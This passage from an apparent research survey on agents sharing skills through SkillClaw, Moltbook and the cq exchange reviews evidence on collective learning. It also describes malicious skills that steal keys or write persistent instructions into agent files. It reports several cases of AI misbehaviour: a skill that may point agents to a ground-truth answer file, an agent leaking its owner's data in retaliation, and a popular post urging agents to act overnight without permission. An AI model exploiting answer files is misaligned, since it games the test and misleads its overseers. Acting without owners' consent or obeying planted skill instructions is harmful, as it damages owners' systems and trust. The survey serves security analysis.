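Another of the paper's examples raises the possibility that a skill could spread a way of cheating on the test. The agent had to write a script that would detect objects in four cases, using the undocumented code of SAM3, a model that finds objects in images. The original agent failed when files it expected were missing. The revised skill included advice to look for other task-related files, which Ma and colleagues say helped the agent find useful ones, including gt_boxes.json.

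In computer vision, "gt" usually stands for "ground truth", the correct answers for a test, and "boxes" are the rectangles that mark objects in an image. If the file held the correct boxes for these four cases, the agent could have copied them without detecting anything.

There isn't enough evidence to say whether the answers leaked. Ma's group doesn't describe what was in the file or how the agent used it. Ding and colleagues write that the correct answers enter the test environment only after the agent has finished, and the benchmark's Hugging Face page, *WildClawBench*, says the same. This counts against a leak, but both descriptions date from May or later. SkillClaw appeared in April, so its experiments must have used an earlier version of the benchmark.

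The file may also have had a legitimate purpose. A related SAM3 task includes cases called "single_box" and "multi_box", in which the boxes seem to be part of the input. If the inference task had similar cases, gt_boxes.json could have contained boxes the agent was supposed to use. Opening the file in the version of the task that Ma's group ran would show whether it did.

The example can't have affected the four reported categories, because the SAM3 task belongs to coding. But it shows a weakness in the nightly test, which scores skills by whether the agent succeeds and how stable the run is. The paper describes no check on how the agent succeeded, and the evolver's published instructions contain no rule against using answer files. A skill that pointed agents to the answer file would easily beat the old version, and SkillClaw would send it to everyone. Owners would gain nothing from it, since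 their own tasks don't come with an answer file.

SkillsBench guards against this by rejecting skills that contain task-specific filenames, expected outputs, or commands copied from the solution. A system like SkillClaw could apply the same check before its nightly test, but general advice to search nearby folders would probably still pass.

### A tested pool and an open forum

SkillClaw's agents never talk to each other. They do their users' work, and a central system decides what the others should learn from it. By contrast, an agent that browses Moltbook reads other agents' posts directly and has to decide for itself what to learn from them.

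| | SkillClaw | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| What agents share | Complete sessions, including failures | Whatever an agent or its owner chooses to post |
| Who writes the lesson | One evolver, using many sessions | The author of the post |
| Testing before use | Old and new versions run on the same tasks | None required |
| How it reaches other agents | Automatically | A reader has to find it, save it and load it later |
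| Working conditions | Same model, similar tools and tasks | Different models, tools and owners |

Each of these differences could remove the benefit. Agents that had to search a large collection without human-selected skills did little better than agents with no skills, and a forum is even less organised than that collection. Doug's command for downloading a paper worked on Doug's machine but failed on Mira's, which a test on Mira's machine would have revealed. A forum author may also leave out the failed attempts that the evolver uses to find faults.

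Central control also has drawbacks. Owners would have to let the system upload their agents' sessions, which could include private email. A faulty or malicious skill that passed the test would reach every agent by the next morning, whereas most agents would probably never see it if it were posted on a forum.

Agents on a forum can also question each other and adapt advice to a particular case, which SkillClaw doesn't allow. Whether such discussion improves their answers is a separate question from whether skill files help. To compare the two approaches, researchers could add a SkillClaw group to the experiment with matched agents described earlier and test every group on new tasks. If the SkillClaw group did better than agents with only their own notes but the forum group didn't, agents would be benefiting from one another's experience only after a central system had selected and tested it.

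## Does discussion among agents help them solve problems?

Agents that share their work often solve hard problems better than the same number of agents working alone, at least when a program can score every attempt. There is much less evidence that discussion itself helps, because in most experiments the agents could also copy each other's best solutions, and in some they had more attempts. Sharing did not help when all the agents already had the same information, or when reading counted against their own budgets.

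### Agents that start afresh each time

Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, tested whether agents can improve when the only thing that lasts is what earlier agents wrote down. Each generation of agents goes through the same steps:

1. An agent with an empty context receives one task, a record of earlier attempts at it, and notes distilled from earlier discussions.
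2. It attempts the task, and the benchmark's scorer records the result.
3. It posts in a forum thread about that task. The post must name the assumption its approach relied on, the evidence, one change for the next agent to try, and a prediction that could prove false.
4. In a second forum, agents discuss which lessons apply to other tasks. After the first round, every post must take a position on an earlier one and cite tasks as evidence.
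5. A language model condenses the threads into notes for the next generation, including which ideas have failed and when each piece of advice applies.

The model, tools and basic instructions stay the same, and no agent keeps memories of its own, so if later agents do better at a task than earlier ones, the shared notes and records must be the reason. An ordinary assistant agent could also improve because its owner corrected it or switched it to a newer model.

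Forum discussion sometimes corrected a bad lesson. In one visual puzzle, an agent had to work out a rule from example grids. It assumed that a marker above a rectangle meant the rectangle should stay unchanged. It failed, and posted a warning that markers don't control direction. Another post contradicted this with a solved puzzle in which the marker's position did determine the direction of movement. The notes for the next generation therefore rejected only the specific rule that had failed, and listed other roles the marker might play. The next agent solved the puzzle by extending the rectangle towards the marker.

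Such disagreements were rare. In one set of runs, 73 of 1,354 posts (5.4%) in the later rounds of the second forum explicitly disagreed with an earlier post. In one of these posts, an agent corrected itself after reading about an attempt at the same exercise in another programming language.

### Ten attempts per task

Wang's group compared the method with two systems that improve by modifying the agent itself, HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. All three used Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 50 tasks from each benchmark. The costs cover every call to the model, including those made during forum discussions.

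| Benchmark | Type of task | Shared notes | Best self-modifying system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Visual puzzles | 86.7%, $76 | 70%, $234 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder visual puzzles | 82.7%, $80 | 60%, $188 |
| Polyglot | Exercises in six programming languages | 68.0%, $126 | 58%, $281 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 64.0%, $208 | 54%, $713 |

The method also solved 43.8% of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, compared with a published 37.6% for the best rival using the same model. With GPT-5.4-mini, it solved more tasks at a lower cost on all four benchmarks in the table.

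These results show that the method is effective and uses few resources, but they don't show that the notes are responsible. Once an agent solves a task, the system counts the task as solved and stops assigning it, so a hard task gets up to ten attempts. If agents without notes had a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, they would solve about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰) within ten attempts. The total would rise every generation even though no agent had learned anything. The paper has no control in which agents make up to ten attempts without notes.

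It also has no ablations (tests that remove one part of a system to see what that part contributes), so it can't show how much the discussion added. One ablation could keep the notes but have each agent write them without reading other agents' posts. Another could tell agents only which earlier answers were wrong, which might help a lot on puzzles with few plausible rules.

A second test did include agents without notes. The researchers froze the notes after ten generations and gave them to new agents, which tried each of 20 unseen tasks once. They had chosen tasks that both models failed in a preliminary run.

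| Benchmark | Model attempting the tasks | No notes | Notes from GPT-5.4-mini | Notes from Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.4-mini | 23.3% | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Haiku 4.5 | 13.3% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Polyglot | GPT-5.4-mini | 8.3% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Polyglot | Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The notes helped in every combination, even when a different model had written them. With 20 tasks, however, a difference of five percentage points is a single task. The note-writing agents had also worked on seven of the Polyglot exercises in another language.

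Before each attempt, an extra call to the model picked out the relevant notes and drafted a short plan for the task. The paper describes no control in which this call ran without notes. In *Who Remembers What?*, a similar control accounted for a few points of the apparent gain. An effect of that size could fully explain some of the Polyglot gains, but most of the puzzle gains are too large.

### From 593 spheres to 604

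*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, an open site where anyone's agent can work on unsolved mathematical problems. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion board and a public verifier, which is a program that scores proposed solutions. Agents can download the best solutions and run the verifier on their own machines as often as they like. A solution has to beat the leader by a minimum margin to take first place.

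The site opened on 19 March 2026. By May, the researchers claimed new records on 11 of its 15 problems. Some of the improvements are tiny. For example, a score for packing circles into a rectangle rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. A score related to the prime number theorem rose much more, from 0.92129 to 0.99490. But the paper says people already had substantially better solutions to that problem than AI systems did, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that all 11 results beat every earlier human or AI solution.

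The best-documented record is for the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as anyone can check with coins. In 11 dimensions nobody knows it, but an earlier AI system had found an arrangement of 593. The agents on EinsteinArena tried to fit 594. For spheres of radius 1, the verifier added up the overlaps between all pairs:

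score = sum of max(0, 2 − distance between the two centres)

Two spheres whose centres are 1.9 apart add 0.1 to the score. An arrangement is valid only if the total is exactly zero. The agents reached zero in stages:

1. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early submissions but stayed far from a valid arrangement.
2. Gradient found a different arrangement with a score of 0.156, which several agents then refined.
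3. The account alpha_omega_agents submitted another new arrangement, which scored 0.0119.
4. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi reduced the remaining overlap without changing the basic geometry. KawaiiCorgi made the most progress by replacing the score with a formula that was easier to minimise, which cut the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.
5. KawaiiCorgi noticed that most of the dot products between the spheres' positions were very close to whole numbers. It made them exact, and the overlap disappeared.

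The researchers then had agents extend this result, so this part of the work was less spontaneous than the first. The agents found that their arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 positions. They kept these and added 108 new ones that didn't follow the whole-number pattern, reaching 604 spheres.

Copying clearly helped, because KawaiiCorgi started from an arrangement that alpha_omega_agents had published. It is less clear whether discussion helped. About a third of the forum posts on this problem were about finding hidden structure in the arrangements. The fifth step used that kind of idea, but there is no record of KawaiiCorgi getting it from a post. The agents' owners could also have suggested some of the steps, since the site doesn't collect information about who runs an agent or how.

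Bianchi's group inferred which agents had built on others' work by comparing 140 features of each submission, using similarity thresholds that they partly chose by hand. If two agents independently reached similar arrangements, this method could therefore wrongly count one as building on the other. The study also had no group of isolated agents, and because agents could test solutions privately, nobody knows how many attempts they made.

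Automatic checking was essential because no forum reader could tell an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ from zero. The original verifier could not either, so the researchers had to upgrade it to 80-digit precision.

### Ten agents together and ten agents apart

A fair test of sharing compares a team with the best result from the same number of separate agents, because the best of ten attempts is usually better than a single attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* makes this comparison on 12 tasks, from writing fast code for graphics chips to formal proofs. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours, and teams of ten shared a forum.

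On one machine-learning task, a single agent scored 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Of the team's 27-point lead over a single agent, 17 points came from having ten attempts and 10 came from sharing.

The team did better than the best of ten separate agents on eight of the 12 tasks and worse on four. On one of the four, almost every attempt scored zero, so the agents had little worth sharing. With a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams clearly led on only three of eight tasks and tied on three others.

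The agents mostly posted what they had tried and what it scored, often with tags such as WIN and FAIL. A post could hold a complete solution. In one run, an agent found a new best solution, and within ten minutes six of its eight teammates had submitted it too. The experiment shows that sharing helped, but not how much of the benefit came from advice and how much from copied code.

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also compared agents that shared their work with agents that worked separately, using Claude Opus 4.6. The sharing agents had a common folder of past solutions, notes and skills, but didn't normally message each other. Four agents sharing a folder beat the best of four separate agents on all three tasks tested.

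On one of these tasks, speeding up a small program, the comparison may not have been equal. The sharing team made 596 scored attempts, while a single agent needed 56 to reach its final score. Four separate agents that stopped at a similar point would have made only about 224. A shape-packing task gives better evidence, because the team made 67 attempts, while four separate agents would have made about 132 by the same estimate.

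On the first task, only 36% of attempts started from another agent's code, but these produced 66% of the new records. Part of this is probably selection, since agents are likely to borrow the current best version, and improving that version sets a record. Qu and colleagues also found that a single agent did worse on all three tasks when it couldn't write notes and skills, though this shows the value of an agent's own notes rather than its peers'.

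Sharing can also save each agent work without making the group learn more from its experience. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents answered 50 questions each while sharing what they learned, and reached a success rate of 62%. A single agent needed about 500 questions, as many as the group answered in total, to do as well. Owners would still benefit, because each agent would need only a tenth of the trial and error.

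### Experiments that found no benefit

*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) studied a setting closer to an open forum than the team experiments were. Each agent pursued its own reward, nobody told it to cooperate, and reading a peer's skill used tokens that the agent could have used for its own work. The agents did build on each other's skills, but groups did no better than independent learners that used the same number of tokens.

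Discussion also failed to help when the agents had nothing new to tell each other. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tested three ways of working together, including debate, on six benchmarks where every agent had the same information. None of the three beat a simple majority vote among agents with the same computing budget. On difficult science questions, confident agents outvoted the one agent that had the right answer.

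The result was different when the answer was spread over more documents than any one agent could read. Agents that organised themselves beat the majority vote, although they often opened the same documents. When a plan assigned different documents to different agents, the group solved more questions than the same number of agents working separately, even if a question counted as solved when any one of the separate agents solved it. Peers are most useful when they know something the reader doesn't, as the physician's agent did when it posted its podcast skill.

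### When everyone copies the same solution

Copying spreads a good solution quickly, but it can stop agents from looking for a better one. According to *The Interaction Tax* (2026), agents that read each other's complete solutions produced more similar ones after one round. When agents worked separately until someone selected or combined their solutions, the solutions stayed varied.

This may be why very large teams did badly in the Qwen3.8-27B experiment. On each of four tasks, 100 agents split into ten separate teams did better than 100 agents in a single team, with a margin of between 8% and 30%. On two of the tasks, the large team did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated. Each large team was run only once or twice, and its forum listed only unread posts and the 100 newest titles, so agents may also have missed useful older posts. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time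 Communication* (2026) tries to prevent convergence by requiring each agent to declare an approach that differs from those its teammates have already claimed.

Agents that run on the same model tend to have the same ideas, so keeping them apart doesn't guarantee variety. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six isolated agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, and five found the same first improvement within two experiments. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents each chose the same main source of training data within the first hour. They had examined only 43 of the 447 available datasets, and later attempts to diversify failed. The agents could read each other's files from the start, so the shared model may not be the only reason they made the same choice.

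### Which causes each study can separate

| Study | Can it rule out extra attempts? | Can it separate discussion from copying? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main test | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, unseen tasks | Yes | No, it tests only the finished notes |
| Bianchi and colleagues | No | No |
| *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* | Yes | No |
| Qu and colleagues | Partly | No |
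| *From Solo to Social Learning* | Yes | No |
| *AutoScientists* | Partly | Yes, by design |

*AutoScientists* has the most useful design for testing whether discussion helps. One version of the system bans messages but still gives every agent the best program so far and a list of failed ideas. Another also removes the program and the list, leaving the agents isolated. The isolated agents reached an error of 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full system. They ran 50 experiments and the full system ran 71, so the extra attempts could explain some of this small difference.

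Automatic scoring is the hardest cause to assess, because nearly all of these agents had it throughout. The Qwen3.8-27B experiment included two tasks with no official score until the deadline, although agents could run their own tests. The team of ten did slightly better than separate agents on one (0.530 vs. 0.520) and worse on the other (0.643 vs. 0.720). Two tasks are too few to show whether the missing score affected these results.

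### Forums without a scorer

No program can check most of the advice on Moltbook. For example, agents there recommended waking an owner at once for anything involving money. Whether that rule is good depends on the owner, who may not notice for weeks if it is bad. Other advice is easier to check. A reader can test a script by running it, and Mira could see immediately that the alternative web address from Doug worked.

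In the experiments, readers could tell from scores which posts were worth copying. Moltbook has votes, but the median post scored zero. SkillClaw, which pools agents' experience centrally, at least tested every revised skill before sending it out. Other agents could in principle catch mistakes through discussion, as happened with the marker puzzle, but agents on Moltbook rarely reply to each other's comments.

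Unreliable lessons can do more damage when they come from peers. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) compared memories of correct examples with memories of agents' own attempts, which could contain mistakes, on website tasks. Switching to the agents' attempts lowered the success rate by 5.9 percentage points when agents shared memories across users, but by only 1.5 points when each used its own. The comparison was uneven, because the shared memories usually came from the same website as the current task and the private ones always came from other sites. Still, it shows a risk that advice closely matching a task will influence the agent more, even when the advice is wrong.

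Agents also don't reliably find the peer who knows the answer. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), only some agents had the information needed to answer a question, and agents that chose whom to ask did worse than if they had picked at random. In one test, GPT-5 consulted the same small model in 294 of 297 interactions. Newer models may choose better.

A forum is therefore most likely to help an assistant agent when a peer has information that the agent lacks and can easily test. Researchers could measure how much the testing matters by running the Qwen3.8-27B forum twice on the same tasks, once with each author's score shown on its posts and once with the scores hidden.

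## What harm can a shared skill do, and do agents catch it?

Running a peer's script shows an agent whether it works, but not what else it does. One skill on ClawHub fetched real weather forecasts and also sent its users' secret keys to an outside address. In January 2026 an agent on Moltbook warned others about a skill that did this, about a week before a security company described one. So agents can catch malicious skills, but there is little evidence that their warnings protected anyone, and security researchers soon found hundreds more.

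### How a skill can do harm

An agent follows a skill's instructions and runs its scripts with whatever permissions the session has, as the blog post *skills registry threat models* (2026) explains. If an owner has allowed an agent to run commands, edit files and use the internet for one job, every skill the agent loads can do the same. The agent may also be logged in to the owner's email or cloud storage. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can act through those logged-in accounts, so its author doesn't have to break into anything.

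Deleting a malicious skill may not undo the damage. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes a skill, presented as an AI religion, whose installer added lines to the agent's SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Both files load in every session, so the lines keep influencing the agent after the skill is deleted. The article calls this skill benign, but an attacker could use the same method to weaken an agent's safety rules permanently.

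The harmful code can also be outside the skill. VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, examined a Yahoo Finance skill that none of them flagged, because it contained almost no code. Its instructions were to download a program from another site before use, and that program was malware. All 314 skills that VirusTotal had analysed from the same account were malicious.

As Willison pointed out, agents that fetch instructions from Moltbook on a heartbeat depend on whoever controls the site. An owner could read every line of the forum's skill before installing it and still not know what the site would serve a week later. ClawHub's *Moltbook* page flagged a copy of the skill as suspicious for this reason, not for anything Moltbook had done, and the scan result was that it was plausibly a normal social-network client. An audit on skills.sh, another skill directory, also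 noted that the skill has agents read and act on posts and messages from strangers.

### The weather skill

By 30 January, an agent called Rufio had reportedly scanned 286 skills on ClawHub with YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns typical of malware. One, disguised as a weather skill, stole credentials. It read the file where many agents keep their API keys (the passwords programs use to log in to online services) and sent the contents to an outside address.

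Another agent, eudaemon_0, publicised the find in a Moltbook post titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". According to Specter (2026), in *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library*, the post estimated that if 10% of Moltbook's 1,261 registered agents installed a popular-looking skill of this kind, it would compromise 126 of them. This was an illustration, not a count of victims. eudaemon_0 proposed four protections:

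1. Authors would sign their skills, so that users know who published them.
2. Each skill would carry a record of who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it.
3. Each skill would list the files, network access and keys it needs.
4. Agents would run security scans and publish the results.

According to *Moltbook Weekly*, a digest written by an agent (BornAgainBeardy, 2026), some of the agents that replied wanted identities and transaction histories on a blockchain, while others preferred to start with a few trusted auditors. Moltbook's official account was among those that wanted the list of permissions first. One agent suggested a market in which agents that had read the code would bet on whether a skill was malicious.

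The thread grew from 700 comments on 30 January to 112,796 by mid-February, and BornAgainBeardy found that growth suspicious. The suspicion is reasonable, since a handful of bots wrote most of the comments in Moltbook's largest threads.

In their month-long study of agent platforms, Chen and colleagues report that agents built verification tools within 24 hours of the discovery, but they don't name the tools or say whether the tools worked. BornAgainBeardy's digest, which covers the period to about 10 February, mentions ClawShield, security software that one agent had posted for a hackathon. But BornAgainBeardy also writes that Rufio's scanning rules "should be public" and wonders whether anyone will build the permission system. Some agents probably wrote checking tools quickly, but the shared defences that eudaemon_0 had asked for still didn't exist more than a week later.

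Evidence from outside the forum matters here because Moltbook's own records were easy to alter. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that a researcher at Wiz was able to edit any existing post.

There is good outside evidence that the skill existed. On 5 February, VirusTotal described a "Weather Data Fetcher" that returned real forecasts and secretly sent out the user's keys. On 17 February, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026), an automated audit, rated the skill a critical risk. It found that the skill read the same file named in the Moltbook post and sent the contents to the same web service. Snyk's *weather-data-fetcher* (2026), an audit from the same day, reached the same verdict. None of these pages mentions the Moltbook post, but the details match so closely that they almost certainly describe the same skill or a copy of it.

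Two days later, the unofficial directory ClawKit was still recommending it. Its *weather-data-fetcher* page, updated on 19 February, labelled the skill "Official Verified", gave it a safety score of 5 out of 5 and included installation instructions.

Nobody has established how many agents installed the skill, whether anyone misused the stolen keys, or whether Rufio's owner had asked for the scan. The post presented the 286 skills as the whole marketplace, but other counts from about that time put the total in the thousands. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* reports that attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 and 29 January. If any were on ClawHub when Rufio scanned it, the scan missed them.

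### What the audits found

Attackers uploaded far more skills over the next few days. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the campaign, known as ClawHavoc, in which 12 accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills. One account published 677 of them. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own skills' download counts and ratings to rank higher in the listings.

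The first large audit, Koi Security's *ClawHavoc*, found malicious skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and software updaters. Later audits covered more skills. *MalSkills* tested an automatic detector on seven registries, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, analysed nearly all of ClawHub. An earlier audit by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *SkillProbe* (2026), looked for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that others could exploit to do harm even if the skill's author meant none.

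| Audit | Skills examined | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, by early February | 2,857 on ClawHub | Audit by a security firm | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Code analysis and a language model | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | About 150,000 in seven registries | Automatic detector, then review by hand | 400 malicious (0.3%) |
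| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 on ClawHub | Three scanners and a language model | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |

The first and last rows don't show that ClawHub became forty times safer. Koi did its audit during an attack in which a few accounts uploaded hundreds of similar skills. By the end of May, ClawHub had more than 20 times as many skills, so all 341 would have made up only 0.5% of the total even if they had stayed online. The last audit also covered only public skills, so it missed any that ClawHub had already removed.

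Vulnerable skills are much more common than malicious ones because carelessness alone can make a skill vulnerable. *SoK* cites a Snyk audit in which 283 of 3,984 skills (7.1%) exposed passwords or keys in plain text. Liu and colleagues found that skills with scripts were about twice as likely to be vulnerable as skills without them.

*MalSkills* gives the clearest figure for false alarms. Its detector flagged 620 skills, and two researchers with security experience confirmed that 400 were malicious. The other 35% were harmless. Many of these false alarms involved skills that download an installer or log in to a remote service, which malicious skills also often do. The reviewers read only the flagged skills, so the study doesn't show how many malicious ones the detector missed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills that researchers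 confirmed by hand. That count is a minimum, because the team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

Koc and colleagues mainly found that the three scanners rarely agree. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 468 were flagged by all three. The researchers don't offer their percentages as estimates of how common malicious skills are. ClawHub's automatic system supplied the labels, nearly all of them from GPT-5.5, and the released data contain no human judgements.

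The scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in files, and it flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, uses a language model to find risks in a skill's instructions and the access it requests. It flagged only 7% of the malicious skills but 75% of the suspicious ones. It also flagged 33% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean, often for good reason. One skill that ClawHub judged clean uses an existing login to copy meeting notes to the owner's computer, which is a risk even though the skill openly describes this.

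None of the three scanners fully monitors what an agent does while using a skill. Koc and colleagues say that running each skill in a sandbox and monitoring its actions would be the most accurate method, but expensive for a whole marketplace. Such a test would have to check more than whether the task succeeded. The weather skill did deliver forecasts, so it could have passed SkillClaw's overnight tests.

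### What ClawHub changed

When the attacks began, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish a skill. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they couldn't review submissions quickly enough, and users had to check skills themselves. Security Affairs reported that most of the malicious skills stayed online after researchers notified the maintainer, who admitted the registry couldn't be secured.

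ClawHub then began scanning skills after publication, using VirusTotal and a language model that analyses code. By the end of May it was checking skills before they entered the catalogue. A system called ClawScan now combines results from three scanners with information about the skill's origin. It rates each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious and produces a summary card for users. Signing, the first of eudaemon_0's proposals, was still only planned.

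These checks are a big improvement on leaving the work to users, but they still miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* found malicious skills on ClawHub after scanning had begun. Unit 42 found two there that posed as assistants for traders, one labelled "Review" and the other ["Pass"]. Agents had to follow instructions from an outside page before either skill would work.

The "suspicious" label may also be too common to be useful. ClawHub gave it to more than a third of skills, 124 for every one it judged malicious, so owners will probably start to ignore it. One skill with the label was a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It did have a real problem, since it could accept commands through channels that weren't clearly disclosed.

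### Do agents object to risky instructions?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments to see how agents respond when a peer tells them to do something. They classed 7,173 posts (18.4%) as "action-inducing", meaning that the post contained at least one word or phrase from a list that included "run", "use", "should", "must" and "how to".

The paper also sorted the comments by keyword. A comment counted as norm enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this", and as endorsement if it contained a phrase such as "good idea". Warnings made up a larger share of comments on action-inducing posts than on other posts, and endorsements made up a slightly smaller share. The exact rates appear only in a chart. Across all posts, most comments were neither, and endorsements outnumbered warnings.

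Manik and Wang conclude that agents selectively regulate risky behaviour, but their evidence is weak because their score relies on a list of words and doesn't measure risk. "You should back up your files" counts as action-inducing, while a post that links to a malicious skill but uses none of the listed words does not. Longer posts are also more likely to contain a listed word by chance.

The comment categories have a more serious problem. If an agent agreed with eudaemon_0's warning that unknown skills are risky, the keyword rules could count its reply as an objection to the post. Some of the apparent resistance to unsafe instructions may therefore be agreement with safety advice. Reading a sample of the comments would show how much.

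The sample of comments is also very small, with about one comment for every seven posts, whereas Chen and colleagues found far more comments than posts. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether any agent carried out an instruction. They would also need to know whether agents that saw a warning were less likely to follow the instruction.

### Finding a threat and stopping it

Agents can recognise some threats. Rufio's find was genuine, and the title of Koi's report credits a bot with finding the 341 malicious skills. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that leaked its owner's private information in retaliation. Other agents called this "digital arson", collectively sanctioned the offender and proposed ways to isolate secrets. In the laboratory study, Doug correctly warned Mira that a researcher was manipulating them.

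The failures are at least as well documented. In Zhang and colleagues' replica of Moltbook, agents saved false claims from posts to long-term memory. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes attackers who used fake AI personas, posing as helpful peers, to promote malicious skills designed to steal cryptocurrency keys. Both authors work for Straiker, which sells AI security products.

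Most of the successes came when an agent was inspecting something for threats, while many of the failures came when it was reading or working normally. This would explain how the same kind of model can audit skills well but miss threats when using them. ClawHub relies on a language model for its verdicts, but it gives that model the whole skill and the scanner results, and asks it only to judge the skill. An agent getting a forecast for its owner has much less reason to check whether the skill steals keys.

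An accurate warning on Moltbook doesn't stop an agent from installing a skill. The agent can install it from ClawHub without visiting the forum, or visit the forum after the warning has dropped out of the feed. ClawHub can block a skill for everyone who installs from it. Agents may therefore help most by reporting suspicious skills to ClawHub, where one confirmed report could protect every later user.

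### Popular advice that is wrong

Some bad advice is well meant. In a post about a "Nightly Build", an agent called Ronin encouraged others to fix one small problem each night while their owners slept. "Don't ask for permission to be helpful," it wrote. "Just build it." The post had 2,611 upvotes by about 10 February. An owner might be delighted with a new shortcut, but an agent might also replace a setup its owner had chosen deliberately, or spend money on something they didn't want. A malware scanner wouldn't flag the post, because it contains no malicious code. Another agent's advice to do only reversible jobs at night would prevent much of the harm.

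Highly upvoted posts are sometimes useful. The warning about the weather skill had 4,936 upvotes by mid-February and was essentially correct, and the popular podcast skill seems to have helped the physician who asked for it. But these are just two memorable successes, and nobody has checked how many equally popular tips failed.

Votes are probably not a reliable guide. Agents upvote partly because their checklist tells them to, and they can upvote a how-to without trying it. One widely shared post, "Moltbook is Broken (And We're Pretending It's Not)", complained that the site rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". Moltbook also lacks confidence scores like those that cq, a knowledge exchange, attaches to its lessons.

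Download counts on ClawHub have similar weaknesses. Some malicious skills from the account VirusTotal examined were among the most downloaded on the site. Even popular skills with no known malicious purpose didn't reliably help agents in *WildClawBench*.

A direct test would be to have agents follow high- and low-scoring how-to posts on identical machines and compare how often the posts worked. That would show whether higher-scoring scripts work more often, but it wouldn't suit advice like Ronin's, which depends on what each owner wants. Owners are the most likely to notice when such advice goes wrong, but they can't vote on Moltbook themselves.

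## How do knowledge exchanges built for agents differ from open forums?

Agents search a knowledge exchange for a particular lesson instead of browsing a feed, and can later record whether the advice worked. The best-documented exchange, cq, has clear procedures for checking and correcting lessons. But so far, agents with unrelated owners have shared very few lessons through it, and its builders have published no evidence that it saves work.

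### Many agents, one bug

Coding agents can't see each other's sessions, so they repeat each other's mistakes. Mozilla.ai, Mozilla's AI company, describes how this usually happens in its launch post, *cq* (2026). An agent writes code that fails automatic tests, works out why, and starts again. Another owner's agent then runs into the same fault and repeats the process, and both owners pay for the tokens.

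Programmers used to look up such faults on Stack Overflow. Mozilla.ai reports that questions there fell from a peak of over 200,000 a month in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025. Language models learned from the site's old answers, but their training data doesn't cover later changes. In *Context for Coding Agents* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that calls GPT-5.2. It used an older OpenAI interface because its training data contained more examples of that one.

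Ng's Context Hub supplies current documentation, which would solve his problem. Mozilla.ai designed cq mainly for faults and workarounds that documentation leaves out.

### How cq works

An owner installs cq in a coding agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The installation includes a skill file that tells the agent when to use the knowledge store:

1. Before unfamiliar work, or after an error, the agent searches by subject tags such as "api", "payments" and "stripe". It can add the programming languages it is using.
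2. cq searches a database on the owner's computer and any remote store the owner has connected. It returns five results by default.
3. The agent takes the advice into account before it writes code.
4. If the agent discovers something that would save another agent time, it proposes a new knowledge unit.
5. Agents that use the unit later can confirm that it worked, or flag it as stale, incorrect or a duplicate.

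At the end of a session, the owner can also run a command that has the agent look back for lessons it missed. Before submitting these lessons, the agent presents them for approval and checks for existing units.

A knowledge unit is a short record with fixed fields, which cq's *Schema* page defines. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), the original proposal for cq, gives the example of a lesson about the payment company Stripe. Web services normally return the code 200 for a successful request and 429 for a request over the rate limit. In the example, Stripe returns 200 in both cases and puts the rate-limit error in the body of the reply.

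| Part of the unit | Contents | Stripe example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What happened, up to 500 characters | Stripe returns 200 for requests over the rate limit |
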